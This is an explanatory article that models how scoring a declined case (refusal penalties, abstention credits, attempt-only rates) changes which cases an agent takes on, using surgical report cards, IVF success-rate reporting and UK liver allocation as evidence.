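# Refusal penalties and abstention: how scoring a declined case changes who gets treated, answered or attempted

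## Acting, declining and the score: the basic model

A refusal penalty is the number of points a decision maker loses for declining a case, regardless of what happens to the case afterwards. Whether to impose one, and how large to make it, is a question wherever someone can accept or decline each of a series of cases and is held responsible for the results. Surgeons choose whom to operate on, and transplant programmes choose which donor organs to accept. A student in an exam that deducts marks for wrong answers may leave a question blank, and a question-answering system may reply that it does not know. In any of these settings, a cautious decision maker can keep a good record by avoiding hard cases, but a penalty meant to prevent this can push the same decision maker into attempts that do harm. Both effects appear in a simple model from decision theory, the study of choice under uncertainty.

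A surgeon must decide whether to operate on a very sick patient with a perforated bowel. The patient has a one in ten chance of being alive in thirty days with the operation and a one in fifty chance without it. The hospital publishes its surgeons' results, and this surgeon cares about them, so the decision may depend on how the hospital records a refusal to operate. The hospital could count the refusal as a failure, the same as a death after surgery. It could leave the refusal out, so that the surgeon's rate covers only operations. Or it could record whether the patient is alive after thirty days, with or without an operation. The choice of method doesn't change the patient's chances, but it may change the surgeon's reasons to operate.

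### Two chances and three payoffs

Two numbers describe a case: p, the chance of a good outcome if the agent acts, and q, the chance of a good outcome if the agent declines. For this patient, p = 0.10 and q = 0.02. The good outcome must be the same for both numbers, here survival for thirty days. If the surgeon declines, someone may still give antibiotics or drain an abscess, or another surgeon may take the case, and q includes all of that. *Evaluating Skilled Experts* (Fong, 2007) includes this possibility in a model of how to score surgeons, where a risky patient whom a poor surgeon turns away may do better with a substitute procedure or with another surgeon. So p depends on the surgeon as well as the patient, and may be higher for a better surgeon.

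The score has three payoffs. A success earns 1, a failure earns −L, and declining earns s, the abstention credit. The expected score is the average of the payoffs, each weighted by its chance. For acting it is

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−L) = p(1 + L) − L,

and for declining it is simply s. Acting has the higher expected score when p(1 + L) − L > s, which rearranges to

**p > (s + L) / (1 + L).**

The right-hand side is the action threshold. Suppose a failure loses as many points as a success earns (L = 1) and declining earns nothing (s = 0). The threshold is then 0.5, far above the sick patient's 0.10 chance of success. Operating has an expected score of 0.10 × 1 + 0.90 × (−1) = −0.80, compared with 0 for declining, so a surgeon who cares only about the score declines to operate.

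A success scores 1 + L more than a failure, and declining scores s + L more than a failure. The threshold is the second difference divided by the first. If declining scores halfway between failure and success, the agent needs a better than even chance of success for acting to have the higher expected score. Raising s raises the threshold, and so does raising L as long as s is below 1. When s = 0, the threshold is 0.2 for L = 0.25 and 0.75 for L = 3.

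The formula does not include q. As long as s is a flat amount, the score gives the surgeon no reason to consider what will happen to a patient who does not get the operation.

Medicine has had a rule of this form since Pauker and Kassirer published *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), which considers a physician who is unsure whether a patient has a disease. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) restates the rule: the physician should treat when p, the probability of disease, exceeds 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating a patient who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating one who does not. Substituting B = 1 − s and H = s + L gives the action threshold. B and H are differences between the outcomes of treated and untreated patients, so they already account for what happens to a patient who goes untreated.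 If a hospital sets s by decree, s no longer depends on that outcome.

The surgeon's situation is closer to a variant that Djulbegovic and colleagues derive for patients whose diagnosis is certain. The physician should then treat when the risk of a bad outcome without treatment exceeds the harm of treatment divided by the fraction of the risk that treatment removes. Here the risk without treatment is 1 − q. Multiplied out, the rule is to treat when treatment prevents more bad outcomes than it causes, which is the condition p > q. They also allow for patients who mind a harm from treatment more, or less, than the same harm from the disease. Comparing p with q ignores such preferences, and a patient who would rather not spend the last week of life in intensive care could reasonably refuse an operation even when p > q.

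Researchers use the same threshold for classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories, when the program may reject an input. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives the standard version, Chow's rule. A right label costs 0, a wrong label costs 1 and a rejection costs c. The program should reject when its most probable label has a probability of 1 − c or less. The surgeon's payoffs become these costs when each is subtracted from the payoff for a success and the result is divided by 1 + L. Then c = (1 − s)/(1 + L), and 1 − c is the action threshold. In the paper's version of the rule, c may vary by input. The counterpart for surgeons would be a credit that varies by patient, which is one way to bring q back into the model.

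### Six patients

The six patients below, whose chances are invented, show how a scoring rule sorts a caseload. Patient E is the surgeon's very sick patient.

| Patient | p (chance if the surgeon operates) | q (chance if the surgeon declines) | Gain from operating, p − q |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.70 | +0.25 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.50 | +0.30 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.20 | +0.30 |
| D | 0.30 | 0.10 | +0.20 |
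| E | 0.10 | 0.02 | +0.08 |
| F | 0.05 | 0.15 | −0.10 |

If the surgeon operates on nobody, the expected number of survivors is the sum of the q column, 0.70 + 0.50 + 0.20 + 0.10 + 0.02 + 0.15 = 1.67. Each operation changes that total by the patient's p − q.

E and F would look much alike on a ward round. Both will probably die with or without surgery, and both are low-chance cases, meaning that acting is unlikely to succeed. But surgery makes E five times as likely to survive and cuts F's chance of survival by two thirds, so only E is worth operating on. A low chance of success is therefore different from a low benefit from acting. The top of the table also shows this difference, since A has the best chance of all but gains less from surgery than B or C.

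A flat credit can get these six patients right by coincidence. With L = 1 and s = −0.85, the threshold is 0.075, which falls between the p values of F and E, so the surgeon operates on the first five and declines F. This works only because F has the lowest p in the table. A patient with p = 0.40 and q = 0.60 would also clear the threshold but should not have the operation.

Physicians and health plans often take the opposite shortcut and choose patients by q alone, giving higher priority to those with a worse outlook without treatment. Inoue (2025) objects in *The High-benefit Approach* that people at high risk are not always the people whom treatment helps. Inoue and two co-authors used data from a large trial of intensive blood-pressure control to compare two ways of choosing whom to treat. The estimated reduction in cardiovascular risk was 1.65 percentage points among people with a systolic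 pressure of 130 or more, and 9.36 points among people with a positive estimated benefit. Some of that gap may result from using estimates from the same trial to choose the second group.

Sheth, Anders and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Alternative Approaches to Care Management Prioritization*, applied the idea to 9,266 adults in Washington State with Medicaid, the American public insurance for people on low incomes. One group of clinics kept ranking patients for outreach by their predicted risk of an emergency visit or hospital stay, while another switched to ranking them by how much outreach was likely to reduce that risk. The clinics that switched had 92.4 fewer such visits per 1,000 member-months relative to those that did not. I would not rely on the exact figure, because managers chose which clinics would switch instead of assigning them at random, and some of the authors work for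 Waymark, the company that ran the outreach.

The British liver transplant system uses the same subtraction. The UK's transplant service, NHSBT, sets out the policy in *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025). A Transplant Benefit Score ranks most adults on the non-urgent list for each liver. The score is the patient's expected survival with the liver on offer minus their expected survival without a transplant, calculated from 16 facts about the patient and 6 about the donor. *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, by Allen, Taylor and colleagues, describes separate statistical models for survival on the list and survival after a transplant. These correspond to q and p, but they predict expected survival rather than a yes-or-no outcome.

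### Where q comes from

For a single patient nobody ever sees both outcomes, as Inoue points out. If the surgeon operates on E, what would have happened without the operation stays unknown. Other patients' records have to supply the missing number, and for q those records are thin. *Enhanced Recovery After Surgery (ERAS®) Society Consensus Guidelines for Emergency Laparotomy* notes that assessments of surgical quality have traditionally excluded patients whom surgeons manage without operating. (A laparotomy is an operation that opens the abdomen.)

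The Royal College of Anaesthetists published the first national figures in May 2026, in *First National NoLap Report launched today* (2026). The audit covers 943 patients in England, Wales and Northern Ireland with a suspected perforation of the bowel or loss of its blood supply, for whom the decision was not to operate. Of these patients, 80.2% died within 30 days and 86.7% within 90 days. So q averaged about 0.20 at 30 days and 0.13 at 90 days, which is low but well above zero.

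NELA's *Year 10 Report Launch* (2025) puts 30-day mortality at 8.1% among 23,560 audited patients who had an emergency laparotomy. Surgeons chose who had an operation, and 80% of the patients without one were at least mildly frail, so comparing the two groups doesn't show that surgery raises a patient's chance of survival from 0.20 to 0.92.

Estimates of q also vary widely with the definition of a declined case. In *Operative and non-operative management for intestinal emergencies*, a study of one centre's records, 22% of patients who did not have surgery died within 30 days, against 63% in an earlier study by McIlveen and colleagues. The later study covered every condition that might need emergency bowel surgery, including many from which people recover without it, whereas McIlveen and colleagues counted patients who needed an operation and did not get one. Among patients in the later study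 with more abnormal vital signs on admission, mortality without surgery was 50.3%. Anyone who wants to score refusals must first decide which patients count as offered.

### Cases in sequence, and chances that only the agent knows

When patients are queuing, a surgeon's choice about one affects the others, because an operating theatre in use for E is not free for B. A transplant surgeon who turns down a liver keeps the patient on the list, and NHSBT tells surgeons to weigh "the risks of awaiting a further offer". The continuation value is what an agent can expect from later opportunities after declining. It is added to s on the declining side of the comparison, and it raises the threshold when acting would use up those opportunities. A record kept as a running percentage complicates the comparison further, because one more death changes the percentage a lot after ten operations but hardly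 at all after a thousand.

The other complication is that whoever keeps the score rarely knows p. Fong makes the fundamental assumption that a surgeon will always have better information about a patient's risk than the scoring mechanism has. Perfect risk adjustment, which compares a surgeon's results with those a statistical model predicts for the same mix of patients, could in theory remove the incentive to avoid risky patients, but imperfect adjustment leaves some of it in place. A hospital that learns of a refusal cannot easily tell whether the patient was an E or an F. In the one prospective study that *The false dichotomy of surgical futility in the emergency laparotomy setting* cites, the main documented reason for not operating was "not fit enough for surgery", which could apply to either. Of the 100 patients in that study who had no operation, about a third were alive after 30 days.

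How much more the surgeon knows is less certain than Fong assumes. *Developing and validating subjective and objective risk-assessment measures for predicting mortality* compares clinicians' own estimates with a risk model, SORT, in 17,845 surgical patients. Given one random patient who died and one who survived, clinicians had assigned the higher risk to the one who died about 89% of the time, and the model's performance was not significantly different. The clinicians also overstated the risk. A surgeon who does this uses too low a p and will turn away some patients whose true chance is above the threshold. However, only 1.05% of these patients died, so the comparison is weak evidence about judgement in cases like E and F.

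Some refusals have no estimate to compare. HQIP, which commissioned the NoLap audit, reports that 27.7% of the cases had no documented formal assessment of risk. Someone scoring those cases later from the files can see that the patient had no operation and whether the patient lived, but not how likely the surgeon thought an operation was to succeed.

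## Counting a refusal as a failure

A hospital that records every refusal to operate as if the patient had died after surgery gives declining the same score as failing. In the formula, s = −L, and the action threshold becomes

**(s + L) / (1 + L) = (−L + L) / (1 + L) = 0.**

When a refusal counts as a failure, acting has the higher expected score whenever p, the chance of success, is above zero. A surgeon who declines loses L points for certain, while a surgeon who operates loses them only if the operation fails, so even a one in a thousand chance of success favours operating. The threshold is zero whatever the size of L, so doubling the points lost for both a death and a refusal would not change it.

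Many ordinary scores have this form, although they are rarely called penalties. If an exam gives one mark for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank, L and s are both 0, and the student should answer every question, even by guessing. Grading AI systems only on accuracy has the same effect. So does any rate that divides successes by all the cases offered, because a declined case stays in the denominator and adds nothing to the numerator.

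A scoring rule can also penalize refusal more than failure. Suppose a failed operation loses 1 point and a refusal loses 1.5. The threshold is then (−1.5 + 1) / 2 = −0.25, and since no probability is that low, the surgeon operates on everyone. Even when the surgeon knows the operation cannot work (p = 0), operating loses half a point less than declining.

### The six patients under a refusal penalty

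With L = 1 and no penalty for declining, the threshold is 0.5 and the surgeon operates on A and B. Patient C's chance is exactly 0.50, and I assume that the surgeon declines ties. The expected number of survivors is 0.95 + 0.80 + 0.20 + 0.10 + 0.02 + 0.15 = 2.22. If the hospital then counts refusals as failures, the surgeon operates on all six, and the expected number of survivors rises to 2.70, the sum of the p column.

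Most of that change is good. The surgeon now operates on C, D and E, which adds 0.30 + 0.20 + 0.08 = 0.58 expected survivors. But the surgeon also operates on F, which lowers F's chance of survival from 0.15 to 0.05. Operating on only the other five would have given 2.80 expected survivors, the highest possible for these patients.

The penalty makes F worse off, but it does more good than harm here because the caseload has only one patient like F. With six such patients and one each of C, D and E, it would lose 0.60 expected survivors and gain 0.58. A surgeon who sees many very frail patients may have a caseload more like that.

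### When acting costs the agent something

A surgeon can lose a night's sleep over an operation or be sued for it, and the score includes neither. Let k be this personal burden, in points. Acting is then better than refusing when p(1 + L) − L − k > s, so the threshold is (s + L + k) / (1 + L). When a refusal counts as a failure, s = −L and the threshold becomes k / (1 + L), which is above zero again.

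The table shows what happens to the six patients when L = 1.

| Score for declining (s) | Private cost (k) | Threshold | Patients operated on | Expected survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | A, B | 2.22 |
| −1 | 0 | 0 | all six | 2.70 |
| −1 | 0.15 | 0.075 | A to E | 2.80 |
| −1 | 0.30 | 0.15 | A to D | 2.72 |
| −1.5 | 0.30 | −0.10 | all six | 2.70 |

A cost of 0.15 happens to produce the best choices because it exceeds the small gain in score from operating on F but not the slightly larger gain from operating on E. At 0.30, the surgeon turns E away as well. As the cost rises, the surgeon turns away the patients with the lowest p first, whether or not surgery would have helped them.

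A hospital could try to cancel the private cost with a heavier penalty. Setting s = −L − k brings the threshold back to zero. But k varies between surgeons and the hospital cannot observe it, so a penalty large enough to bring the most reluctant surgeon's threshold down to zero will push a more willing surgeon's below zero. The last row of the table shows this, where the extra penalty is 0.50 and the private cost is 0.30.

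The private cost of acting can also be negative, as when a clinic earns a fee for each procedure. If refusals count as failures, the fee alone makes a hopeless procedure worthwhile for the clinic.

### Why anyone would score refusals this way

One reason to count a refusal as a failure is to stop agents from picking easy cases. A surgeon who operates only on patients A and B has an expected success rate of 87.5% if the record leaves refusals out. If refusals count as failures, turning away a patient who might have survived surgery can no longer improve the record. The surgeon's expected rate is then 1.75 successes out of six, or 29%, and it rises to 45% if the surgeon operates on all six patients.

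The other reason is to stop agents from declining cases to avoid work. When a refusal scores 0 and a failure loses points, a surgeon who never operates outscores one who takes on hard cases and fails at most of them. Counting refusals as failures ranks the idle surgeon last, though whether this is the best way to discourage idleness depends on how burdensome the work is. Transplant regulators have a similar worry about programmes that turn down usable organs.

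The rule also requires little information. The hospital needs only the number of cases the surgeon was offered and the number of successful operations, and it doesn't have to estimate p or q for anyone. But the list of cases offered must be complete, and in fertility treatment such a list has been hard to get.

### Fertility clinics: births per cycle or births per embryo

A patient having *in vitro* fertilisation (IVF) usually takes drugs that make the ovaries ripen several eggs at once. The clinic collects the eggs, fertilises them in a laboratory and transfers one or more embryos to the uterus. Each round of treatment is called a cycle, and many cycles stop early. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) collects the results. Its *Reporting of Pregnancy Success Rates from Assisted Reproductive Technology (ART) Programs* (2015) defines a cancelled cycle as one that began but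 did not proceed to egg collection or embryo transfer. The reasons it lists include illness, the patient's withdrawal, and too weak or too strong a response to the drugs. Too strong a response can lead to ovarian hyperstimulation syndrome and a stay in hospital.

A cancellation can be like declining E, because a patient with a weak response may lose a small chance of a baby. It can also be like declining F, because a patient with a dangerously strong response may be better off stopping.

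American law requires clinics to report a success rate that a cancelled cycle lowers as much as a failed transfer does. The U.S. Code's *Assisted reproductive technology programs* defines this rate as pregnancies that end in a live birth divided by "the number of ovarian stimulation procedures attempted". The Society for Assisted Reproductive Technology (SART), the American clinics' professional society, tells patients in *Cycle cancellation* that its two per-cycle statistics are "negatively affected by cancelled cycles". The law also requires a second rate, per successful egg collection, which leaves out cycles that stop before that point. Before the law passed in 1992, clinics were advertising success rates of 25% to 50% when fewer than 15% of procedures nationally led to a live birth, as Amy Sparks, a past president of SART, told Mark Trolice in an interview.

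The British regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), instead calculates its headline figure by dividing live births by the number of embryos transferred, so a cycle with no transfer does not affect it (*Assumptions and methodology for CaFC success rates*, 2025).

The British measure counts births per embryo transferred, for a reason unrelated to refusals. A clinic scored on births per cycle can raise its rate by transferring two embryos at once, which often produces twins. A respondent's submission in HFEA's *IfQ beta feedback findings paper* describes a randomised trial that Thurin and colleagues published in 2004. Transferring two fresh embryos led to a live birth in 43% of cases, against 30% for one, but the multiple birth rate was 33% against 1%. Dividing by embryos reverses the comparison, because 100 double transfers produce 43 births from 200 embryos (21.5%),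 while 100 single transfers produce 30 births from 100 embryos (30%).

*Developments in IVF warrant the adoption of new performance indicators* (2017) argues for counting every cycle, including cancelled ones. It accepts that the British measure, by leaving out cancelled cycles, removes some of the differences between clinics' patients from the comparison. But this also removes differences in how clinics stimulate the ovaries and when they cancel, which a patient choosing a clinic has reason to care about. The paper concludes that no single measure can cover both effectiveness and safety.

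The two denominators can give very different results for the same treatment. *Time associations between U.S. birth rates and add-Ons to IVF practice* reports that between 2010 and 2016, the American live birth rate fell from 30.2% to 22.2% per cycle started, but only from 36.8% to 36.3% per embryo transfer. Some of the per-cycle fall may reflect timing, because by 2016 many clinics were freezing all the embryos from a cycle and transferring them later. A cycle without an immediate birth could therefore still have led to one.

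Genetic testing of embryos shows a similar split. Clinics use a test called PGT-A to pick embryos with the normal number of chromosomes, and some patients end up with none to transfer. *Conflicting Conclusions in PGT-A* finds a significant improvement in live births per transfer but no benefit per cycle started. The regulator, HFEA, acknowledges in its *Choose a Fertility Clinic consultation* that its headline figure doesn't reflect patients who start a cycle but have no embryo left after the test. The 273 responses gave it little guidance, since births per embryo transferred had an average rating of 3.37, births per cycle started had 3.22, and two other options fell in the same narrow range.

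### Refusing before the count begins

Counting cancelled cycles as failures affects a clinic's success rate only after a cycle has started. Suppose a clinic has had 30 births from 100 cycles, and a new patient has a 10% chance of a birth. If the clinic turns her away at the first consultation, its rate stays at 30.0%. If it starts and completes a cycle, its expected rate is 30.1 out of 101, or 29.8%. If it starts a cycle and then cancels, its rate is 29.7%. The clinic therefore has a reason to turn her away and, if it does start a cycle, to avoid cancelling it.

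Under the CDC's rules, a stimulated cycle starts on the first day a patient takes drugs to stimulate her ovaries. Clinics must register each cycle within four days of that start, which makes it difficult to wait for a poor response and then leave the cycle out. The CDC also selects 5% to 10% of clinics each year for a visit to check their reports against medical records. The rules and visits don't cover a patient whom the clinic advised against treatment, because she has no cycle to report.

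SART warns readers of its clinic reports that some physicians may feel ethically obliged to treat well-informed patients with a poor prognosis. A clinic run by such physicians will have a lower success rate per cycle than an equally skilled clinic that sends those patients elsewhere.

Clinics can also treat a patient in a category that the published rate omits. American reports used to leave out embryo banking, in which the clinic freezes all the embryos from a cycle for later use. Kushnir, Barad and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Embryo Banking on U.S. National Assisted Reproductive Technology Live Birth Rates*, counted 27,564 banking cycles among the 121,351 fresh cycles that American clinics began in 2013 with patients' own eggs. Banking's share of these cycles rose from 15.5% among women under 35 to 56.5% among women over 44. For the oldest group, the published live birth rate was 1.6%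 per fresh cycle, and it fell to 0.7% when the researchers included the banking cycles in the denominator.

They then compared the 110 clinics that banked more than the national average with the other 357. The clinics that banked more had a higher birth rate per thawed cycle, 41.8% against 33.4%, and nearly the same rate per fresh cycle, excluding banking cycles. Dividing all births by all fresh cycles started gave them a lower rate, 32.8% against 38.8%.

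That comparison does not show that banking harmed patients. It is not adjusted for age, and banking was most common among older women, who have fewer births under any treatment. Some embryos frozen in 2013 will also have led to births in later years. Kushnir and colleagues reply that births in 2013 from embryos banked earlier make up for these, but if banking was growing quickly, as they report, there would have been too few of those births to do so. Several of them also work at a New York fertility clinic, so they were assessing competitors.

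*Reporting in vitro fertilization cycles to the Society for Assisted Reproductive Technology* (Kulak, Jindal and colleagues, 2016) tracked the share of each clinic's cycles that had a published pregnancy result. The number of clinics with a share below 80% rose from 2 in 2004 to 30 in 2012. Clinics with a lower share tended to have higher live birth rates among women under 35, but the correlation was weak, at −0.17 overall and −0.26 among the 21 most extreme clinics. The researchers make no claim about intent, and a clinic that banked embryos for purely medical reasons would look the same in these data as one that did so to protect its live birth rate.

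British critics describe a similar practice involving natural-cycle IVF, which uses no stimulating drugs and was once outside the headline figure. The submission that described Thurin's trial accuses clinics of steering patients with few remaining eggs towards natural cycles, though it concedes that some patients choose them. It gives 2014 figures for one London clinic, where 313 stimulated cycles led to 81 births (25.9%) and 379 natural cycles led to 26 (6.9%). The combined rate was 15.5%. Progress Educational Trust's *An open letter to the HFEA about Choose a Fertility Clinic* also raises the possibility of such steering, and objects that the per-embryo figure rewards clinics that filter patients before the transfer.

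SART changed its main measure in 2016. The new rate covers every cycle started for egg collection, so a banking cycle can no longer drop out of it. It counts a birth from any embryo transferred within a year of the collection. Sparks says the CDC soon made similar changes. But Sparks adds that more patients now store embryos over several cycles before they try to become pregnant. If such a patient waits more than a year, her cycle counts as a failure even if everything went as she planned.

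### What the doctors report

The most direct evidence about refusals is an April 2012 survey of American fertility doctors, reported in *Public reporting of IVF outcomes influences medical decision-making and physician training* (Gunderson, Jungheim and colleagues, 2020). Of the 1,019 doctors surveyed, 323 replied. Among those who answered the question, 93.9% believed that public reporting at least sometimes led other doctors to deny IVF to patients with a poor prognosis. Only 42.9% said it influenced their own treatment decisions. When asked how, 44 doctors wrote that they denied care to such patients, about 16% of those who had answered the question about their own practice.

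The gap between 93.9% and 16% could mean that doctors are reluctant to admit turning patients away, or that they think worse of their competitors than they should. The survey asked about public reporting in general, and clinics at the time published rates per cycle, per egg collection and per transfer, so the answers cannot show which of these rates made doctors more selective.

None of these studies compares how often clinics cancel cycles or turn patients away under the two denominators, so the evidence on the central question is thin. SART's change in 2016 would allow a before-and-after comparison of cancellations, because the registry records them, but no such record exists for patients refused at the first consultation. *Is meaningful reporting of national IVF outcome data possible?* (2010) recommends that clinics publish their policies on which patients they accept and when they cancel,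 which would show the rule a clinic applies but not how many people it turns away.

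## Leaving refusals out of the record

A hospital can instead count only the operations that a surgeon performs. The record is then an attempt-only rate, successes divided by attempts, and a refusal changes neither number. Suppose a surgeon has S successes in n attempts and is considering one more patient, whose chance of success is p. Operating would bring the expected rate to (S + p)/(n + 1). This is higher than S/n when n(S + p) > S(n + 1), which simplifies to

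**p > S/n.**

The threshold for operating is the surgeon's own current success rate. A surgeon with a 60% rate improves it, on average, only by operating on patients with a better than 60% chance of success. If the rate climbs to 70%, operating on patients with a 65% chance will, on average, lower it.

In the basic model's terms, declining scores 0 and a failure loses L = R/(1 − R) points, where R is the current success rate. At a rate of 50%, a failure loses as much as a success earns. At 95% it loses 19 times as much, because a surgeon needs 19 successes for each death to keep the rate at 95%.

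The table shows what happens as a surgeon works down the list of six patients.

| Patients operated on | Expected success rate | Expected survivors among all six |
|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 1.92 |
| A, B | 87.5% | 2.22 |
| A to C | 75% | 2.52 |
| A to D | 63.75% | 2.72 |
| A to E | 53% | 2.80 |
| all six | 45% | 2.70 |

The surgeon with the highest survival rate operates only on A, adding just 0.25 expected survivors to the 1.67 expected without surgery. The surgeon who does the most good has a survival rate of 53%. Operating on E or F lowers the rate, although one operation helps the patient and the other harms him.

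Few surgeons would operate on A alone, because they also have to earn a living. Kolstad (2013), in *Information and Quality When Motivation Is Intrinsic*, notes that American heart surgeons usually earn a separate fee for each operation and that the fee exceeds the cost. That gives them a reason to accept patients, which offsets the rate's incentive to refuse them.

### Adjusting for risk

Most research on attempt-only rates concerns coronary artery bypass surgery, in which a surgeon routes blood around a blocked artery of the heart. *Risk Aversion and Public Reporting. Part 2* (Shahian, Jacobs and colleagues, 2017) gives figures for 44,918 bypass patients in New York between 1990 and 1992. Patients with a predicted risk of death of 7.5% or more made up 7.3% of the total but about 39% of the deaths, as calculated from those figures. By refusing that group, a surgeon with an average mix of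 patients could have cut a death rate of 3% to 2% without operating any better.

Risk adjustment is meant to prevent this. A statistical model predicts each patient's risk of death from recorded facts such as age and heart failure. The sum of these predictions is E, the expected deaths among the surgeon's patients, and O is the number who died. Pennsylvania's published figure, as Kolstad describes it, is O/E multiplied by the state's average death rate. An O/E ratio below 1 means fewer patients died than the model predicted.

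Let d be a new patient's true risk of death with this surgeon, and e the risk that the model predicts. Operating changes the expected ratio to (O + d)/(E + e), which is lower than O/E when E(O + d) < O(E + e), or

**d/e < O/E.**

An operation's expected effect on the surgeon's score now depends on how the patient's true risk compares with the prediction. Suppose a surgeon has had 3 deaths in 100 operations, against 3 predicted, and considers a patient with a predicted risk of 20%. If the true risk is also 20%, the expected ratio of actual to predicted deaths stays at 3.2/3.2 = 1.00. If the patient is frailer than the records show and the true risk is 30%, the ratio rises to 3.3/3.2 = 1.03. If the true risk is 10%, it falls to 0.97.

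With perfect predictions, an average surgeon would have no reason to turn E away, but no reason to turn F away either, because the score still doesn't include q, the chance of survival without surgery.

### Why selection can still pay

Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, give several reasons why surgeons may avoid sick patients even when a report card adjusts for risk. One, which Fong also assumes, is that surgeons know things about their patients that the data leave out. For example, a database may record that a patient has diabetes but not how severe it is.

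Suppose a model predicts a 20% risk for each of ten patients, but five have a true risk of 10% and five have a true risk of 30%. The model is right on average, so a surgeon who operates on all ten can expect 2 bad outcomes against 2 predicted, a ratio of 1. A surgeon who can tell the two groups apart and operates only on the healthier five can expect 0.5 bad outcomes against 1 predicted, a ratio of 0.5. Selecting patients this way makes the surgeon appear twice as good, although the operations are no better.

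Selecting patients can also benefit a weak surgeon who has no information beyond what the model uses. Suppose this surgeon's patients die 5% more often than predicted if they are fairly healthy, but 50% more often if they are very sick. Refusing the very sick brings the surgeon's ratio of actual to predicted deaths down to 1.05, close to that of an average colleague. Dranove and colleagues point to indirect evidence that skill matters more for sicker patients, who travel further and pay more to reach good hospitals.

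Chance gives surgeons another reason to refuse patients. If the surgeon with 3 deaths against 3 predicted accepts the patient whose predicted and true risks are both 20%, the ratio will rise to 4/3.2 = 1.25 if the patient dies and fall to 3/3.2 = 0.94 if the patient lives. The average is still 1.00, but a surgeon who fears a place at the bottom of a published ranking may decline the patient. The fear is more reasonable when the record is short, which is one of the problems in scoring surgeons over time.

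Surgeons and hospitals can also raise e, the predicted number of deaths, after deciding to operate, by upcoding, which means recording patients as sicker than they are. If extra diagnoses raise e from 3 to 4, three actual deaths give a ratio of 0.75 instead of 1. Green and Wintfeld (1995) found that between 1989 and 1991 the share of New York bypass patients recorded as having renal failure rose from 0.4% to 2.8%. The recorded share with congestive heart failure rose from 1.7% to 7.6%, and the share with chronic lung disease from 6.9% to 17.4%.

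New York officials replied that the state had changed its definitions and corrected underreporting in the first year, after which the figures settled. Some wrong codes were probably honest mistakes. In *Public reporting of surgical mortality*, Burack (1999) reports that 45% of the New York heart surgeons who answered a survey picked the wrong definition of chronic lung disease. But state auditors found that some hospitals had inflated risk factors and some had left out patients who died. Upcoding also hurts honest hospitals, because when many healthy patients are recorded as having a diagnosis, it predicts less risk for the patients who really have it.

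Shahian and colleagues argue that surgeons worry too much about high-risk patients hurting their records. In the New York data, the adjusted death rate was 2.94% for high-risk patients and 3.02% for the rest. In a later study of 494,955 bypass patients at 1,002 American sites, the fifth of sites with the riskiest patients had a ratio of 0.80, so taking such patients improved their recorded results.

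These results are reassuring only about the patients who had surgery. If surgeons refuse patients who look worse than their predicted risk, the remaining high-risk patients will do better than predicted, and the model will seem to overestimate their risk, which favors surgeons who accept them. The hospitals that take the sickest patients may also be better hospitals, as Shahian and colleagues acknowledge. Neither study shows how the ratio would have changed if the refused patients had been included.

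### Report cards for bypass surgery

New York began publishing hospitals' adjusted death rates for bypass surgery in December 1990, and soon added rates for individual surgeons. Pennsylvania followed in November 1992. Surgeons in both states told researchers that the reports affected which patients they accepted.

Schneider and Epstein surveyed heart specialists in Pennsylvania and published the results in 1996. Sixty-three percent of the surgeons said they were less willing to operate on severely ill patients who needed a bypass, and 59 percent of the cardiologists said it had become harder to find a surgeon for such patients.

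Burack's survey went to all 150 heart surgeons in New York State in 1997, and 104 (69.3%) replied anonymously. In the previous year, 62% of respondents had refused to operate on at least one high-risk bypass patient, mainly because of public reporting. Yet 70% said their practice had not changed. Both answers can be true if most of these surgeons refused only a patient or two. Refusals were more common among surgeons with fewer than 100 cases a year, whose published death rates change more with a single death.

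Burack also compared bypass patients with patients with a tear in the first part of the aorta, whose results New York did not publish. Surgeons declined to operate on a larger share of the high-risk bypass patients. Public reporting may be the reason, but a bypass patient can often take drugs or have a less invasive procedure instead, whereas a torn aorta usually kills without surgery. In the model's terms, q is higher for the bypass patients, so surgeons might have declined more of them even without public reporting.

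A refused patient may also find a surgeon elsewhere. *Risk Aversion and Public Reporting. Part 1* (Shahian, Jacobs and colleagues, 2017) describes a study by Omoigui and colleagues (1996) that looked for such patients at the Cleveland Clinic in Ohio. The clinic received 61.4 bypass patients a year from New York between 1980 and 1988 and 96.2 a year between 1989 and 1993, while referrals from other states were falling. The New Yorkers also had a higher expected death rate than patients from any other referral area.

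Critics answered that the first report came out almost two years into the second period, and that the expected death rate of the New York patients barely changed after it. The increase was also only about 35 patients a year, when nearly 15,000 New Yorkers were having bypass surgery annually. In a study of Medicare, the public insurance for older Americans, Peterson and colleagues found that the share of New York's bypass patients who left the state was between 12.5% and 14.3% in 1987–89 and fell to 11.3% in 1992.

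New York officials also pointed out that the number of high-risk patients having bypass surgery in the state rose from 804 in 1990 to 1,391 in 1992. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because hospitals' own records determined who counted as high-risk, and recorded risk factors rose sharply in those years. The Medicare figures don't have that problem but, like the Cleveland figures, they leave out anyone who never had an operation.

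### Following the patients who had no surgery

Dranove and colleagues dealt with this gap by following every Medicare patient aged 65 or over who went to hospital with a new heart attack between 1987 and 1994, about 1.77 million people. A heart attack is an emergency, so hospitals have little control over who arrives, and the group includes patients whom surgeons turned down. They compared the change in New York and Pennsylvania after the report cards with the change in other states over the same years. They measured how sick patients were by hospital spending on them in the year before the heart attack.

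By this measure, bypass patients in the two states became 3.7% to 5.3% healthier relative to those in other states, but heart attack patients did not become healthier. The chance of a bypass within a year of a heart attack rose by 0.6 or 0.9 percentage points from a base of 13.1%, depending on when the reports are assumed to have taken effect. The extra operations went to healthier patients.

The results for deaths depend on which patients are counted. The one-year death rate among bypass patients fell by about 1 percentage point relative to other states, which agrees with earlier studies that credited the report cards with better surgery. Among all heart attack patients, the rate rose by 0.45 percentage points from a base of 33%, though this increase was only borderline statistically significant.

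Among sicker patients, those who had been in hospital in the year before their heart attack, the rate of readmission with heart failure rose by about 2 percentage points. Their death rate rose by 0.82 percentage points assuming New York's report cards took effect in 1993, but the increase was smaller and not significant assuming they took effect in 1991. Dranove and colleagues concluded that the report cards did more harm than good, at least in the short run.

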